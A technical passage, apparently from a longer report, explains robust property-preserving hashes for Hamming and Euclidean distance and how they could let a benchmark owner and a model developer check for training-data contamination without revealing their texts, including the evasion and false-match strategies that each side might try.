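The log₂ C(n, t) bound does not apply to the gap version, because its proof requires Eval to distinguish distance t − 1 from distance t + 1. Without the robustness requirement, a 1998 method by Kushilevitz, Ostrovsky and Rabani gives digests of O(λ) bits for any constant relative gap, regardless of n and t.

The digest is again Ax modulo 2, but A is now sparse. Each row selects some positions at random, and the corresponding digest bit is the parity of x at those positions. That bit differs between x and y exactly when they differ in an odd number of the selected positions. The probability of this rises with the distance between the strings, up to a limit of one half. With a suitable density, a digest bit differs with probability 25% at distance t and 37.5% at distance 2t. Eval counts the differing bits and compares the total with a cutoff between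 the totals expected at those two distances. By a standard tail bound, 3,550 bits keep the probability of error on a fixed pair below one in a trillion, however long the strings are. For strings of a million bits and t = 1,000, an exact hash would need at least 11,400 bits.

This hash fails once the adversary knows A. Because A has fewer rows than columns, Gaussian elimination quickly finds a nonzero z with Az = 0. For every x, the strings x and x ⊕ z have the same digest, and since a random solution z has about half its bits set to 1, they differ in about n/2 positions. A hostile benchmark owner could start from the bit string of a well-known web page and immediately compute a distant string that falsely matches it, but would still have to write a text that produces that string.

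Keeping A secret is not a complete defence. Hardt and Woodruff proved in 2013 that an adversary who sees only the answers can defeat any linear sketch for Euclidean distance over the real numbers, and Boyle and colleagues conjectured that the same is true for Hamming distance. *A Strong Separation for Adversarially Robust ℓ0 Estimation for Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the conjecture for real matrices whose nonzero subdeterminants are not too small, and also gave attacks over the integers and over finite fields. The adversary gradually identifies the coordinates that the sketch retains a lot of information about and sets them to zero in all later queries. The sketch then depends only weakly on the remaining coordinates, so vectors with few nonzero entries produce nearly the same sketches as vectors with many.

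For a sketch with r rows, the attack takes about r^8 queries over the integers and r^3 over finite fields, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 rows, that is about 10^24 queries over the integers, which is impractical, and 10^9 over finite fields. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (2025) extends the Euclidean result to integer sketches, using a number of queries polynomial in r log n.

All these attacks exploit linearity, and Boyle and colleagues avoid them with non-linear hashes. But nobody knows whether a robust hash for the gap version can, like the non-robust one, have digests whose length does not depend on n and t. Holmgren and colleagues report that they know of no construction, even a heuristic one, with digests shorter than t log(n/t) bits. They also know of no technique for proving that robust hashes need longer digests than non-robust ones, since every existing lower bound for robust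 hashes also holds for non-robust ones.

### A robust hash for Euclidean distance

A search for semantic duplicates could compare embeddings, which are vectors that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, usually in Euclidean distance. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) gives a robust hash for that distance. The hash takes a vector of n whole numbers between 0 and B, multiplies it by a random matrix with m rows and normally distributed entries, and rounds the result to a grid. The evaluator then measures the distance between two digests directly.

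The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such a projection roughly preserves the distances between points fixed in advance. An adversary who knows the matrix can again look for a vector that it maps to zero, but the vector's entries are not usually small whole numbers, and once they are rounded, the matrix no longer maps it to zero. Some pairs of inputs have digests that are far too close together, by a factor of about (2B+1)^(n/m), but the best efficient algorithms that Bogdanov and colleagues found for finding such pairs achieve a factor of only about B√(n/m).

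The quality of the hash depends on its distortion, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance divided by the smallest factor to which an efficient adversary can shrink one. For bit strings, the distortion is about n/m, and the digest is shorter than the input only if n is well above m log m. With m = 1,000, the distortion must therefore be more than about 10. The Euclidean distance between two bit strings is the square root of their Hamming distance, so a distortion of 10 corresponds to a factor of 100 in Hamming distance. Such a hash could not reliably distinguish a pair with 50 differences from a pair with almost 5,000, so it would be a poor detector of near-copies.

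Even this figure assumes that no efficient algorithm does much better than theirs. Bogdanov and colleagues support the assumption with evidence about one class of algorithms. Their proof based on standard lattice problems rules out only shrinking by factors well above B√n. Putting such a factor into their formula gives a distortion of at least about Bn/√m. Distances between different inputs range only from 1 to B√n, so this bound gives no useful information about distance and leaves only collision resistance.

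For text, the embedding is another weak point. Bogdanov and colleagues cite work on "adversarial semantic collisions", which are inputs with different meanings but the same or similar embeddings. They suggest combining their hash with an embedding for which such collisions are infeasible to find, but leave open how to build one. A cheating developer would look for the opposite error, where rewording a text keeps its meaning but moves its vector far from the original. The hash cannot correct either error because it preserves only the distances between the vectors it is given.

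## How the Hamming-distance constructions work

Cryptographers have built robust hashes for Hamming distance from well-studied assumptions, and the best have digests far shorter than the strings. The main designs appeared between 2019 and 2022. Each lets Eval measure the difference between x and y from their digests alone, and includes a cryptographic check that nobody can feasibly defeat. Below, n is the length of the strings, t is the threshold, and ℓ is the output length of the cryptographic hash inside the construction, often about 256 bits.

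### Hashing many overlapping samples

Boyle and colleagues built the first robust hash in 2019, for the gap version of the threshold query. Their hash function consists of k subsets of the n positions, S₁ to S_k, and an ordinary collision-resistant hash g. To hash x, one reads the bits of x in each subset and applies g to each sample:

h(x) = (g(x|S₁), …, g(x|S_k)).

Eval counts the entries in which two digests differ and outputs "close" if the count does not exceed a cutoff.

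Each subset resembles one table of a bit-sampling LSH, but Eval counts the subsets on which the two strings disagree, whereas LSH looks for one table in which they agree. The subsets are chosen so that any t differences fall into few of them and any (1 + δ)t differences fall into many, wherever the differences lie.

Boyle and colleagues take the subsets from an expander graph, a sparse network in which every small group of nodes on one side has many neighbours on the other. Holmgren and colleagues showed in 2022 that random subsets also work. With δ = 1, they put each position into each subset with probability 1/(8t). A given subset then contains at least one of t differing positions with probability at most 12.5%, and at least one of 2t with probability at least 18.75%. The cutoff is 15% of k. If k is large enough, almost certainly no set of differing positions puts the count of affected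 subsets on the wrong side of the cutoff.

An adversary therefore gains nothing by choosing where two strings differ. The only other way to fool Eval is to find a collision in g, meaning two different samples with the same value under g, which would lower the count for a distant pair.

The drawback is a long digest, because each of the k entries takes ℓ bits. With δ = 1 and 256-bit hashes, the constants in the proof by Holmgren and colleagues give a digest shorter than the input only if n is more than about two million times t.

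Boyle and colleagues also have a design with shorter digests, which repairs the sparse parity matrix A from the previous section. It converts each string into a longer one with relatively few 1s before multiplying it by A. The solutions of Az = 0 that Gaussian elimination finds are about half 1s, so they no longer correspond to valid inputs. Robustness then depends on a new assumption, roughly that nobody can feasibly find a vector with many 1s, but still few enough to count as sparse, whose product with A has few 1s.

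### Comparing polynomials at a hidden point

*Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* (Nils Fleischhacker and Mark Simkin, 2021) gave the first robust hash for the exact threshold query. The paper calls two inputs "close" if their distance is strictly below t.

1. Turn the string into a set. For each position i, the set contains 2i − 1 if the bit is 1 and 2i if it is 0. The string 101 becomes {1, 4, 5}, and 100 becomes {1, 4, 6}. Each differing position gives each set one element that the other lacks.
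2. Turn the set into a polynomial with those elements as its roots. Here p_x(z) = (z − 1)(z − 4)(z − 5) and p_y(z) = (z − 1)(z − 4)(z − 6), with all arithmetic modulo a large prime q.
3. Record the values of the polynomial at 2t fixed points. These values make up most of the digest.

To compare two digests, Eval divides the values of p_x by those of p_y. The common factors cancel, so in the example the quotients are values of (z − 5)/(z − 6). For strings at distance d, the remaining numerator and denominator each have degree d. If d is below t, the 2t values are enough to reconstruct this fraction exactly.

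If the strings are far apart, the reconstruction may produce a wrong fraction u/v that fits the recorded values. Eval can detect this by testing the fraction at one more point, r. But an adversary who knew r could look for distant strings whose wrong fraction also passes this test, so the hash function has to hide r.

Its description therefore contains g, g^r, g^(r²), …, g^(rⁿ), where g generates a group in which exponents are hard to recover. Anyone can combine these elements into g^(p_x(r)) without learning r, and this value completes the digest. Eval then checks whether p_x(r)·v(r) = p_y(r)·u(r) using a bilinear pairing, which in effect multiplies two hidden exponents.

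Anyone who found a false alarm, meaning a distant pair that passes the check, could use it to compute r. For such a pair, r is a root of the nonzero polynomial p_x·v − p_y·u, which has fewer than n + t roots, so they could list the roots and test each one against g^r. This would break the n-strong bilinear discrete logarithm assumption that nobody can feasibly find r from the published powers. Fleischhacker and Simkin introduced this assumption for the hash, but it is weaker than some that cryptographers already used.

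The digest takes (2t + 1) log₂ q bits. The hash also works on strings over larger alphabets and directly on sets of equal size, where it tests how many elements the sets do not share. It could therefore compare sets of shingles without first writing them as long bit strings.

The main drawback for an audit is that whoever generates the hash function knows r. The proof does not rule out false alarms caused by that party, so a developer should not let the benchmark owner generate the function.

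### A table that peels apart

*Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2022, the final version of the 2021 preprint) removed both the secret and the new assumption. It keeps the set encoding but stores each set in a table based on a data structure called an invertible Bloom lookup table.

The table has k rows. In each row i, a public function r_i assigns every possible element to a column. Inserting an element a adds its hash value A(a) to its assigned cell in every row. The finished table is the digest.

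Eval subtracts one table from the other. Elements in both sets cancel, leaving a table of the elements in only one. For 101 and 100, these are 5 and 6. Suppose one row puts 5 and 6 in the same column and another row separates them. In the first row, their shared cell contains A(5) − A(6), which Eval cannot decode directly. In the second, one cell contains just A(5), which Eval identifies by comparing it with the hash values of all possible elements. Eval then subtracts A(5) from every cell to which 5 belongs. This leaves −A(6) in the shared cell, so Eval can identify 6 too.

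This peeling continues until the table is empty or no cell contains exactly one element. If the table is empty, Eval counts the elements it removed, which is twice the number of differing positions. If peeling gets stuck, Eval outputs "far".

In the original data structure, an adversary who knows the functions r_i can look for a few elements that share cells in every row. The defence is to use enough rows that almost certainly no such small set exists. For strings of a million bits, the proof requires 295 rows, and the chance that any such set exists is then below one in 10³⁶.

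Eval could also peel an element that was never there, if the sum of several hash values in a cell matched another element's hash value. Such sums may exist, but finding one means solving the short integer solution (SIS) problem, which is to find a nonzero vector s with small entries such that As = 0 modulo q, given a random matrix A. SIS is at least as hard as the worst case of a well-studied lattice problem, and every known algorithm for that problem takes exponential time.

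Hashing requires only additions and some simple functions, with no exponentiations. The hash function's description is a public random string, which a short seed can replace if one models a hash function as perfectly random. No party needs to hold a secret like r.

The digest is still long because each cell holds a full lattice hash. Holmgren and colleagues give its length as O(tℓ log n), which includes only the rows needed to cover all small sets. Fleischhacker and colleagues use at least λ rows to make the failure probability negligible, so the length becomes O(tℓλ) when λ is larger than log n.

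### A syndrome and a tag

The design with the shortest exact digests comes from Holmgren and colleagues. It uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can correct a limited number of errors. A linear code has a parity-check matrix P, with Pc = 0 for every valid codeword c. If errors e change c into c + e, the receiver computes the syndrome P(c + e) = Pe, which depends only on the errors. A decoder can work out e from the syndrome if e has at most t nonzero entries.

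The hash uses the same calculation on strings that need not be codewords. The digest of x is

h(x) = (Px, g(x)),

where g(x) is a short tag. Given two digests, Eval subtracts the syndromes and obtains Px − Py = P(x − y), the syndrome of the difference. The decoder lists every vector e with at most t nonzero entries that has this syndrome. If x and y are close, one of these candidates is their true difference. If they are far apart, the list may contain wrong candidates or nothing.

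Eval uses the tag g to identify wrong candidates. The tag is homomorphic, so Eval can compute g(x − y) from g(x) and g(y). Eval outputs "close" if some candidate e satisfies g(e) = g(x − y), and "far" otherwise.

The non-robust version uses the universal hash from the previous section as its tag, and collisions in that hash are easy to find. The robust version uses a homomorphic hash whose collisions are infeasible to find. One option is the Pedersen hash, which multiplies random group elements g_i for the positions where x has a 1. Its collision resistance follows from the hardness of discrete logarithms, and dividing one tag by another gives the tag of the difference. The other option is Ajtai's hash, Ax modulo q for a random matrix A, whose collision resistance relies on the hardness of the short integer solution (SIS) problem.

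### An example with seven bits

The [7,4] Hamming code has seven-bit codewords and three parity checks, and it corrects one error. Column j of its parity-check matrix is the number j in binary. The syndrome of a string is therefore the exclusive-or (bitwise sum modulo 2) of the binary numbers of the positions that contain a 1.

The seven positions have the weights 12, 45, 7, 83, 30, 61 and 94, and the tag is the sum of the weights of the positions that contain a 1, modulo 101. This tag is far too short to be secure but has the right structure. The example uses three strings, with t = 1.

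| String | Bits | Syndrome | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1011001 | 001 | 95 |
| y, which differs from x at position 5 | 1011101 | 100 | 24 |
| z, which differs from x at positions 1, 2 and 4 | 0110001 | 110 | 45 |

For x and y, the syndromes combine to 001 ⊕ 100 = 101, which is binary for 5. Eval's candidate is a single difference at position 5. That position has weight 30, so the tags should differ by 30 or −30, and −30 is 71 modulo 101. The actual difference is 95 − 24 = 71, so Eval outputs "close".

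For x and z, the syndromes combine to 001 ⊕ 110 = 111. This is the exclusive-or of 001, 010 and 100, but also the binary number 7. The decoder is built to find a single difference, so it wrongly returns position 7, which has weight 94. If that were the only difference, the tags would differ by 94 or by −94, which is 7 modulo 101. They actually differ by 95 − 45 = 50, so Eval rejects the candidate and outputs "far".

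The syndrome alone would make every pair of strings appear close, because its three bits have only eight possible values, one for no difference and one for a single difference at each of the seven positions.

### Why the robust version uses ternary codes

In the example, Eval had to consider both 30 and −30 because a binary syndrome shows where two strings differ but not which of them has the 1. Which string has the 1 determines the sign, and the tag depends on that sign. Eval can try both signs for one difference, but t differences have 2^t combinations of signs.

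A binary tag would avoid the problem, since 1 and −1 are equal modulo 2. But Holmgren and colleagues know of no collision-resistant hash from standard assumptions that is homomorphic over bit strings, and they leave finding one as an open problem. The Pedersen and Ajtai hashes work modulo larger numbers, where 1 and −1 are different.

The construction therefore switches to a ternary code. The entries of x − y are always 0, 1 or −1, and in arithmetic modulo 3 the value 2 represents −1, so a ternary syndrome can represent the difference with its signs. Any code over a field of odd characteristic would work, and 3 is the smallest such characteristic.

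The matrix from the example also corrects one error modulo 3. The ternary syndromes of x and y are 220 and 021, and their difference is 202. This is twice column 5, which equals minus column 5 modulo 3, so the decoder finds the position and that y has the 1 there. For x and z, the difference is 121, which is neither a column nor twice a column, so Eval can answer "far" without using the tag. The tag is still necessary in general, because if x had a 1 at positions 1, 2 and 4 and the other string had a 0 at each, the difference would be 111, and the decoder would again propose position 7.

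Each ternary digit takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so the syndrome can be up to 58% longer than with a binary code of the same rate.

### Versions that need only an ordinary hash

Holmgren and colleagues also combine a syndrome with the overlapping samples of Boyle and colleagues. Eval first uses the samples to rule out pairs at distance (1 + δ)t or more. For the remaining pairs, it uses a binary code that corrects (1 + δ)t errors to recover the difference exactly, then counts the 1s. This turns the gap version into an exact one using any collision-resistant hash. No weaker assumption is enough, because every robust hash for the exact query is itself collision-resistant. But the digest is about as long as it would be with the samples alone.

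A simpler scheme works if the benchmark owner runs the comparison itself, because the owner has its own items in full. The developer sends the binary syndrome of each piece x together with an ordinary hash of x. The owner computes the syndrome of its item y, decodes the difference between the two syndromes and uses the result to work out a candidate for x. It then hashes the candidate and compares the result with the developer's hash. Holmgren and colleagues describe this as an easy extension of secure sketches. The scheme needs neither a homomorphic tag nor a ternary code. The full construction is necessary when a third party holds only digests from both sides.

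### Digest lengths compared

The last column gives approximate lengths for million-bit strings and a threshold of 1,000, assuming any hashes, group elements and field elements are 256 bits each.

| Design | Assumption | Version | Digest length | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping samples (2019) | any collision-resistant hash | gap | O((t log(n/t) + λ)ℓ) | longer than the input |
| Polynomials and pairings (2021) | n-strong bilinear discrete logarithm | exact | (2t + 1) log₂ q, or O(tℓ) | 512,000 bits |
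| Peelable table (2022) | SIS | exact | O(tℓ log n), or O(tℓλ) with λ rows | longer than the input |
| Syndrome and homomorphic tag (2022) | discrete logarithm or SIS | exact | O(t log n + ℓ) | 40,000 bits |
| Syndrome and overlapping samples (2022) | any collision-resistant hash | exact | O(tℓ log(n/t) + λℓ) | longer than the input |
| Lower bound for any design | none | exact | log₂ C(n, t) | 11,400 bits |

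The digests described as longer than the input use the constants from the proofs, and better tuning would shorten them somewhat. The 40,000 bits consist of a Reed–Solomon syndrome of about 2t log₂ n bits and a Pedersen tag.

The syndrome design compresses so well because it incurs the cryptographic overhead only once. The other exact designs store about t values of cryptographic size, or more, while a syndrome needs only about 2 log₂ n bits per unit of t. For the same reason, the syndrome design can still compress when t is a small constant fraction of n, whereas the earlier exact designs compress only if t is below about n/ℓ.

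Lin and colleagues later combined property-preserving hashes with ordinary digital signatures, so that a signature still verifies after a few changes to the signed text. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* cites the list decoding in the syndrome design as the inspiration for its approach, which uses codes for a different distance.

### Why no choice of inputs can hide a copy

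The proof of the syndrome design shows that it guards against missed copies better than robustness requires. The proof starts with any two strings x and y whose digests the parties have computed correctly.

**If x and y differ in at most t positions, Eval always outputs "close".** By linearity, Px − Py = P(x − y). The decoder lists every vector with this syndrome and at most t nonzero entries, so x − y is on the list. Its tag matches because the tag is homomorphic. No step involves chance or a cryptographic assumption.

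**If x and y differ in more than t positions, a wrong answer reveals a collision in g.** Every candidate e on the list has at most t nonzero entries, so e ≠ x − y. Eval outputs "close" only if some candidate whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1 satisfies g(e) = g(x − y), which means e and x − y are different inputs with the same tag. Anyone who found such a pair of strings x and y could run the decoder to obtain this collision, so false alarms are infeasible to find if collisions are.

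Short digests make some errors unavoidable, as the packing argument in the previous section showed. This design makes all of them false alarms.

The polynomial hash has the same asymmetry. When the distance is below the threshold, the reconstructed fraction equals p_x/p_y, so the check passes at every r. Fleischhacker and Simkin prove that the probability of a missed copy is exactly zero. In Boyle and colleagues' construction, each position belongs to exactly D of the overlapping subsets, so two strings with at most t differences disagree in at most tD entries. They set the cutoff at tD, where t is the lower end of the gap, and point out that even an adversary with unlimited computing power could not make Eval return "far" for such a pair.

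The peelable table gives a weaker guarantee. A close pair decodes only if peeling does not get stuck, which depends on the random choice of the functions r_i. There is a tiny chance of a bad choice, and a developer who could choose the functions might pick bad ones deliberately. The proof for close pairs also relies on the SIS assumption. If several hash values added up to the value of another element, Eval could peel the wrong element, get stuck and output "far". So the table does not rule out that a developer with unlimited computing power could cause it to miss copies.

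### What this means when the developer wants the answer "absent"

A developer that has trained on benchmark items wants Eval to output "far". With the syndrome design, no amount of studying the hash function helps the developer achieve this. The attack on MinHash in the section on LSH replaced 20 of an item's 200 features and was certain to escape the banded search. If the parties represent those feature sets as bit strings, the replacements change 40 bits, so the syndrome design always flags the altered item when t is at least 40.

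A "far" verdict therefore proves that the two hashed strings are more than t apart. If every comparison in an audit gives this verdict, no hashed piece of the corpus lies within t of any item. This holds even if somebody broke the discrete logarithm or SIS assumption before the audit, so the previous section's warning about broken assumptions applies here only to "close" verdicts. The evaluator also doesn't need a new function for every audit, as it would with an LSH.

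The cryptographic assumption mainly protects the developer, because a hostile benchmark owner is the one who wants false alarms. The developer should therefore care more than the owner about how the tag is generated. An owner that chose the group elements of a Pedersen hash could know relations between them that make collisions easier to find. The parties can prevent this by deriving the elements from a public random seed. A developer that chose the elements still could not hide a copy, as long as the code is the one agreed on and the tag is homomorphic.

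The remaining error, a false match, is also easier to correct than a missed copy. If the developer disputes a match that Eval reports, someone both sides trust can measure the distance between the two texts, though that person would see one benchmark item and one piece of the corpus. A missed copy would probably stay hidden, because nobody would have a reason to inspect a pair that Eval had marked "far".

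A developer can still cheat in two ways, by submitting digests of something other than its training data or by rewording an item until its bit string differs from the original's in more than t bits. The amount of rewording needed depends on how the parties turn text into bits.

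## Turning benchmark text into bits

None of the robust hashes described so far measures edit distance. The Hamming-distance designs compare two bit strings position by position, so the parties must first encode each text as a bit string, in such a way that a small edit to the text flips only a few bits.

### Why raw characters fail

The obvious encoding is the one computers already use, with eight bits per character, but it fails as soon as a copy gains or loses a letter. If "the largest planet" becomes "then largest planet", the first three characters still match, but the extra "n" pushes everything after it one place to the right, and the remaining 15 characters of the original no longer match. If someone inserts one letter at the start of a 600-character item, the two versions agree only where the text has the same character twice in a row, so by this measure the copy is as far from the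 original as an unrelated text would be.

Edits that keep the length unchanged cause a different problem, because the number of bits they flip depends on which letters are swapped. In ASCII, changing "cat" to "bat" flips one bit, while changing "pat" to "oat" flips five. *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* warns that the Hamming distance between strings encoded this way has no meaningful interpretation. Its hash can work on the characters directly, so that each changed character counts once, but an inserted letter still shifts every character after it.

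### Shingle sets as bit strings

A shingle set does not record where in the text each shingle occurs, so an insertion affects only the shingles around it. To turn the set into a bit string, reserve one position for every possible shingle and write a 1 at the positions of those that occur in the text. Two such strings differ exactly at the shingles that occur in one text but not the other. For shingle sets A and B, the Hamming distance is therefore the size of their symmetric difference:

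d(A, B) = |A| + |B| − 2|A ∩ B|.

A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ different five-word shingles. That is too many to list, so a public hash function maps each shingle to one of n = 2³² (about 4.3 billion) positions. The positions of the 1s fully describe the n-bit string, so there is no need to write it out.

A 100-word benchmark item has 96 five-word shingles, the first starting at word 1 and the last at word 96. If no shingle occurs twice, the item's bit string contains 96 ones. A word in the middle of the item belongs to five shingles.

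| Change to the item | Shingles lost | Shingles gained | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace the first word | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| insert a word in the middle | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| delete a word in the middle | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| replace a word in the middle | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| replace two neighbouring words in the middle | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| replace ten words, each at least five words from the next | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| substitute an unrelated item of the same length | 96 | 96 | 192 |

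A threshold of t = 100 therefore tolerates the replacement of any ten words. For two texts with 96 shingles each, the distance is 192 minus twice the number of shared shingles, so t = 100 flags every pair that shares at least 46 of them.

After ten isolated replacements, the Jaccard similarity is 46/146 ≈ 0.32. A MinHash search with 20 bands of 5 would flag such a pair about 6% of the time, while the syndrome design always flags it. An eleventh isolated replacement raises the distance to 110, and the robust hash then correctly outputs "far". Raising the threshold can produce false matches. At t = 190, one shared shingle would be enough for a match, and many exam questions contain "which of the following is".

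The proof of robustness starts from the bit strings, so it does not cover the step that produces them. If the encoding treats "Planet" and "planet" as different words, a developer can escape detection by changing the capitalization of 11 well-spaced words. Both sides must clean up their texts by the same rules before hashing, for example by converting capitals to lowercase, removing punctuation, and replacing look-alike letters from other alphabets. No theorem shows that a given list of rules is complete.

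### A digest longer than the text

With a Reed–Solomon code, the syndrome takes about 2t·log₂ n = 2 × 100 × 32 = 6,400 bits, and the tag adds about 256. Switching to a ternary code doesn't add bits here, because Holmgren and colleagues need proportionally fewer ternary digits. At six characters per word, including the space, the item has 600 characters, or 4,800 bits, so the digest is more than a third longer than the item.

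The hash still compresses its input, but only in a formal sense, because nearly all of the 4.3 billion input bits are zeros. A plain list of the positions of the item's 96 ones takes 96 × 32 = 3,072 bits, and an evaluator with two such lists can compute the distance without any special hash. An item with at most t ones can also be decoded from its own syndrome, so the syndrome does not hide the list.

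The comparison is the same for longer texts. Each replacement the threshold allows adds 20 × 32 = 640 bits to the digest, while each word adds 48 bits to the text and 32 to the list. The digest is therefore shorter than the text only if the threshold allows replacing fewer than about 7.5% of the words, and shorter than the list only if it allows fewer than about 5%.

A better code would shorten the digest somewhat. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* gives a length of about t·log₂ n bits for Hamming-distance digests, which is 3,200 bits in this example. Binary BCH codes, a standard family, achieve that length, and a binary code is enough when the benchmark owner runs the comparison. The digest would still be slightly longer than the list.

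The general lower bound, log₂ C(n, t), is about 2,675 bits for these values. Its proof uses a uniformly random string, in which about half the bits are ones. A text would need about two billion shingles to produce such a string, which is unrealistic. The bound cannot hold for strings with only 96 ones, because an optimally packed list of the ones' positions takes about 2,574 bits and is enough to answer every threshold query exactly.

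Other bounds cover sparse inputs. Fleischhacker and colleagues use strings with at most t − 1 ones to prove that the digest length must grow at least in proportion to t·log(n/t) when the error is small enough. For sets of equal size, *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* proves a bound of order t·log t. Neither result gives a constant that would determine the digest length for a 100-word item, but both show that digests must get longer as the tolerance grows.

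### Too few positions

With only 2³² positions, it is easy to find different shingles that share one. These collisions can make two texts seem closer than they are but never further apart, so they can cause false alarms but cannot hide a copy.

A hostile benchmark owner could build a nonsense text to match a known 100-word passage. They would add two words at a time, trying different pairs until the newest shingle maps to one of the passage's positions. Reaching 46 matches would take about three billion tries, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The robust hash would then correctly classify the two bit strings as close, although the texts have nothing in common.

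The set-based hash in *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* avoids this by first applying a collision-resistant hash to every element. That requires much longer positions, typically 256 bits.

| What the developer sends for 100 words | Approximate length in bits |
|---|---|
| plain text | 4,800 |
| list of 32-bit positions | 3,072 |
| syndrome and tag, 32-bit positions | 6,700 |
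| list of 256-bit positions | 24,600 |
| polynomial hash of the set, 256-bit positions | 26,100 |
| syndrome and tag, 256-bit positions | 51,500 |

The parties could keep the 32-bit positions if they treated a match only as a reason to examine the two texts. A "far" verdict would be as reliable as before.

### An item inside a long document

Suppose a web page of 5,000 words contains the item word for word. The page has 4,996 shingles, of which 4,900 are not in the item, so the distance is 4,900. An unrelated page of 4,700 words is closer, at a distance of 4,792, so no distance threshold can separate pages that contain the item from pages that do not.

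A more useful test would check whether the page contains at least 46 of the item's shingles, whatever else is on it. The impossibility results of Boyle and colleagues for set disjointness and similar properties limit any digest that could support this test. If the page includes 45 known shingles, perhaps from a standard copyright notice, the evaluator can invent an item from these 45, one further shingle i and 50 that occur nowhere. This item reaches an overlap of 46 exactly when the page contains i, so trying every i reveals all the other shingles on the page, as in the argument for disjointness. For arbitrary sets of this size, the digest would therefore need about 105,000 bits, or 21 per shingle.

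As with MinHash, the remedy is to cut the corpus into windows about as long as the items. The impossibility argument still applies to a 100-word window, but with 45 shingles already known, the digest has to reveal only 51 more, which requires about 1,400 bits. A digest for windows could therefore be shorter than the packed list of 2,574 bits, by at most a little under half. These figures are for arbitrary sets of shingles. Real text is more predictable because neighbouring shingles share four words, so a digest designed only for real text might be shorter still.

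The windows must also overlap. If they do not, a copied item can fall across a boundary, with 50 words on each side. Each window then shares 46 shingles with the item, and the four shingles that cross the boundary appear in neither window. The distance to either window is exactly 100, so t = 100 still detects a perfect copy. Replacing one word in each half hides the copy.

If the nearest window starts o words before or after the copy and the copy has k replaced words, the distance is at most 2o + 10k. Starting a new window every 20 words keeps o at 10 or less, which allows eight replacements. Starting one at every word allows all ten. But even with a window every 20 words, the developer sends five digests for every 100 words of text. At 6,400 bits each, the digests take up nearly seven times as much space as the corpus.

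One window length does not suit every item. An eight-word question has four shingles, so it is at most 96 + 4 = 100 away from any 100-word window, and with t = 100 every comparison would count as "close". Short questions need shorter windows and a lower threshold. The owner can cut a long item into pieces of the window length. The parties must agree on the lengths before the developer starts hashing.

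A dishonest developer can also exploit the windows without changing a word. If it splits an item into halves separated by other text, each half still shares 46 shingles with some window and gives a match. If it splits the item into three roughly equal parts, no part shares more than 30, so the distance is at least 132 and there is no match. A test would be needed to determine whether a model could still learn the answer from the scattered parts.

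### Shorter fingerprints

Search engines and deduplication software often use a much shorter representation called SimHash. To compute one bit, SimHash uses a hash function to assign +1 or −1 to each shingle in the text, adds up the values and records whether the total is positive. Repeating this with 1,024 hash functions gives 1,024 bits. Similar texts have similar totals, and the share of bits that differ between two texts is roughly the angle between their shingle vectors divided by 180 degrees.

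Replacing ten isolated words in the 100-word item produces an angle of about 61 degrees, so about 350 of the 1,024 bits differ. Two unrelated items differ in about 512 bits, and either count typically varies by only about 16. A cutoff at 430 would therefore separate the two cases well, and the fingerprint would be about a fifth as long as the text.

Applying a robust hash to the fingerprints would barely shorten them. For n = 1,024 and t = 430, the lower bound of Holmgren and colleagues is about 1,000 bits, almost the length of the fingerprint itself. Robust hashing also would not fix the main weakness, which is that the separation between 350 and 512 bits holds for texts chosen without regard to the hash functions. A developer who knows the functions can try many replacement words and keep those that flip the most bits. Comparing the robust hashes would then correctly show that the two fingerprints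 are far apart, although the texts are close.

The same applies to binarised embeddings, which keep only the sign of each coordinate. They are equally short and may recognise a paraphrase that shares no shingles with the original. But they come from a trained neural network, and nobody has proved how much a small change to the text can alter its output.

Apple's NeuralHash, whose false matches were discussed in the first section, shows how such a system can fail. According to *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, many image hashes of this kind extract features from the picture and then hash the resulting vector. NeuralHash used a neural network to extract the features. Holmgren and colleagues describe the whole function as essentially intended to be a robust property-preserving hash (PPH) for similar images.

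Attackers could produce a false match by adjusting the pixels of an unrelated picture step by step. They could also alter a picture imperceptibly until its hash no longer matched. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* describes one such evasion attack, which treats finding a similar picture with a different hash as an optimisation problem.

A robust hash in the second step would have made the comparison of feature vectors reliable. It might also have rejected some of the known false matches, which needed to agree only in the final bits. But, as with text embeddings, it could not have corrected errors in the vectors themselves.

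*Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* therefore applies its hash to the pixel values, without a neural network in between. To escape detection, an attacker must change the pixels by more than the threshold, which visibly damages the picture if the threshold is high enough. Shingle sets offer a similar guarantee for text. A developer that keeps a 100-word item in one piece must change at least 11 words to escape at t = 100, however well it knows the hash function. But a question with 11 changed words can still read naturally and have the same answer.

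## What the digests reveal to those who hold them

The parties exchange digests so that neither has to show its texts. Adversarial robustness doesn't guarantee that secrecy, because it only guarantees that the comparison gives correct answers. The developer risks exposing its texts when the benchmark owner runs the comparison, since the developer's digests cover the whole corpus, and both parties risk exposing theirs when a third party runs it.

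The examples below mostly use the shingle encoding from the previous section, in which a 100-word text has 96 five-word shingles, each shingle maps to one of 2³² positions, and t = 100.

### Testing guesses

The hash function is public and deterministic, so anyone who holds a digest can hash a guessed text and run Eval on the pair. They can do this offline, undetected, as often as they like. With a robust hash they can confirm near misses, whereas an ordinary hash would let them confirm only an exact guess. At t = 100, Eval returns "close" for any 100-word guess that shares at least 46 shingles with the hidden text.

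Many benchmark questions follow a template or adapt a textbook exercise, so an attacker could try to guess them by having a language model write thousands of variants. Guessing is even easier against a corpus, because the holder of its digests can test any web page, book or leaked email to find out whether the developer collected it. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* concedes that property-preserving hashes by definition cannot prevent this, because a digest has to show whether its input is close to a given one.

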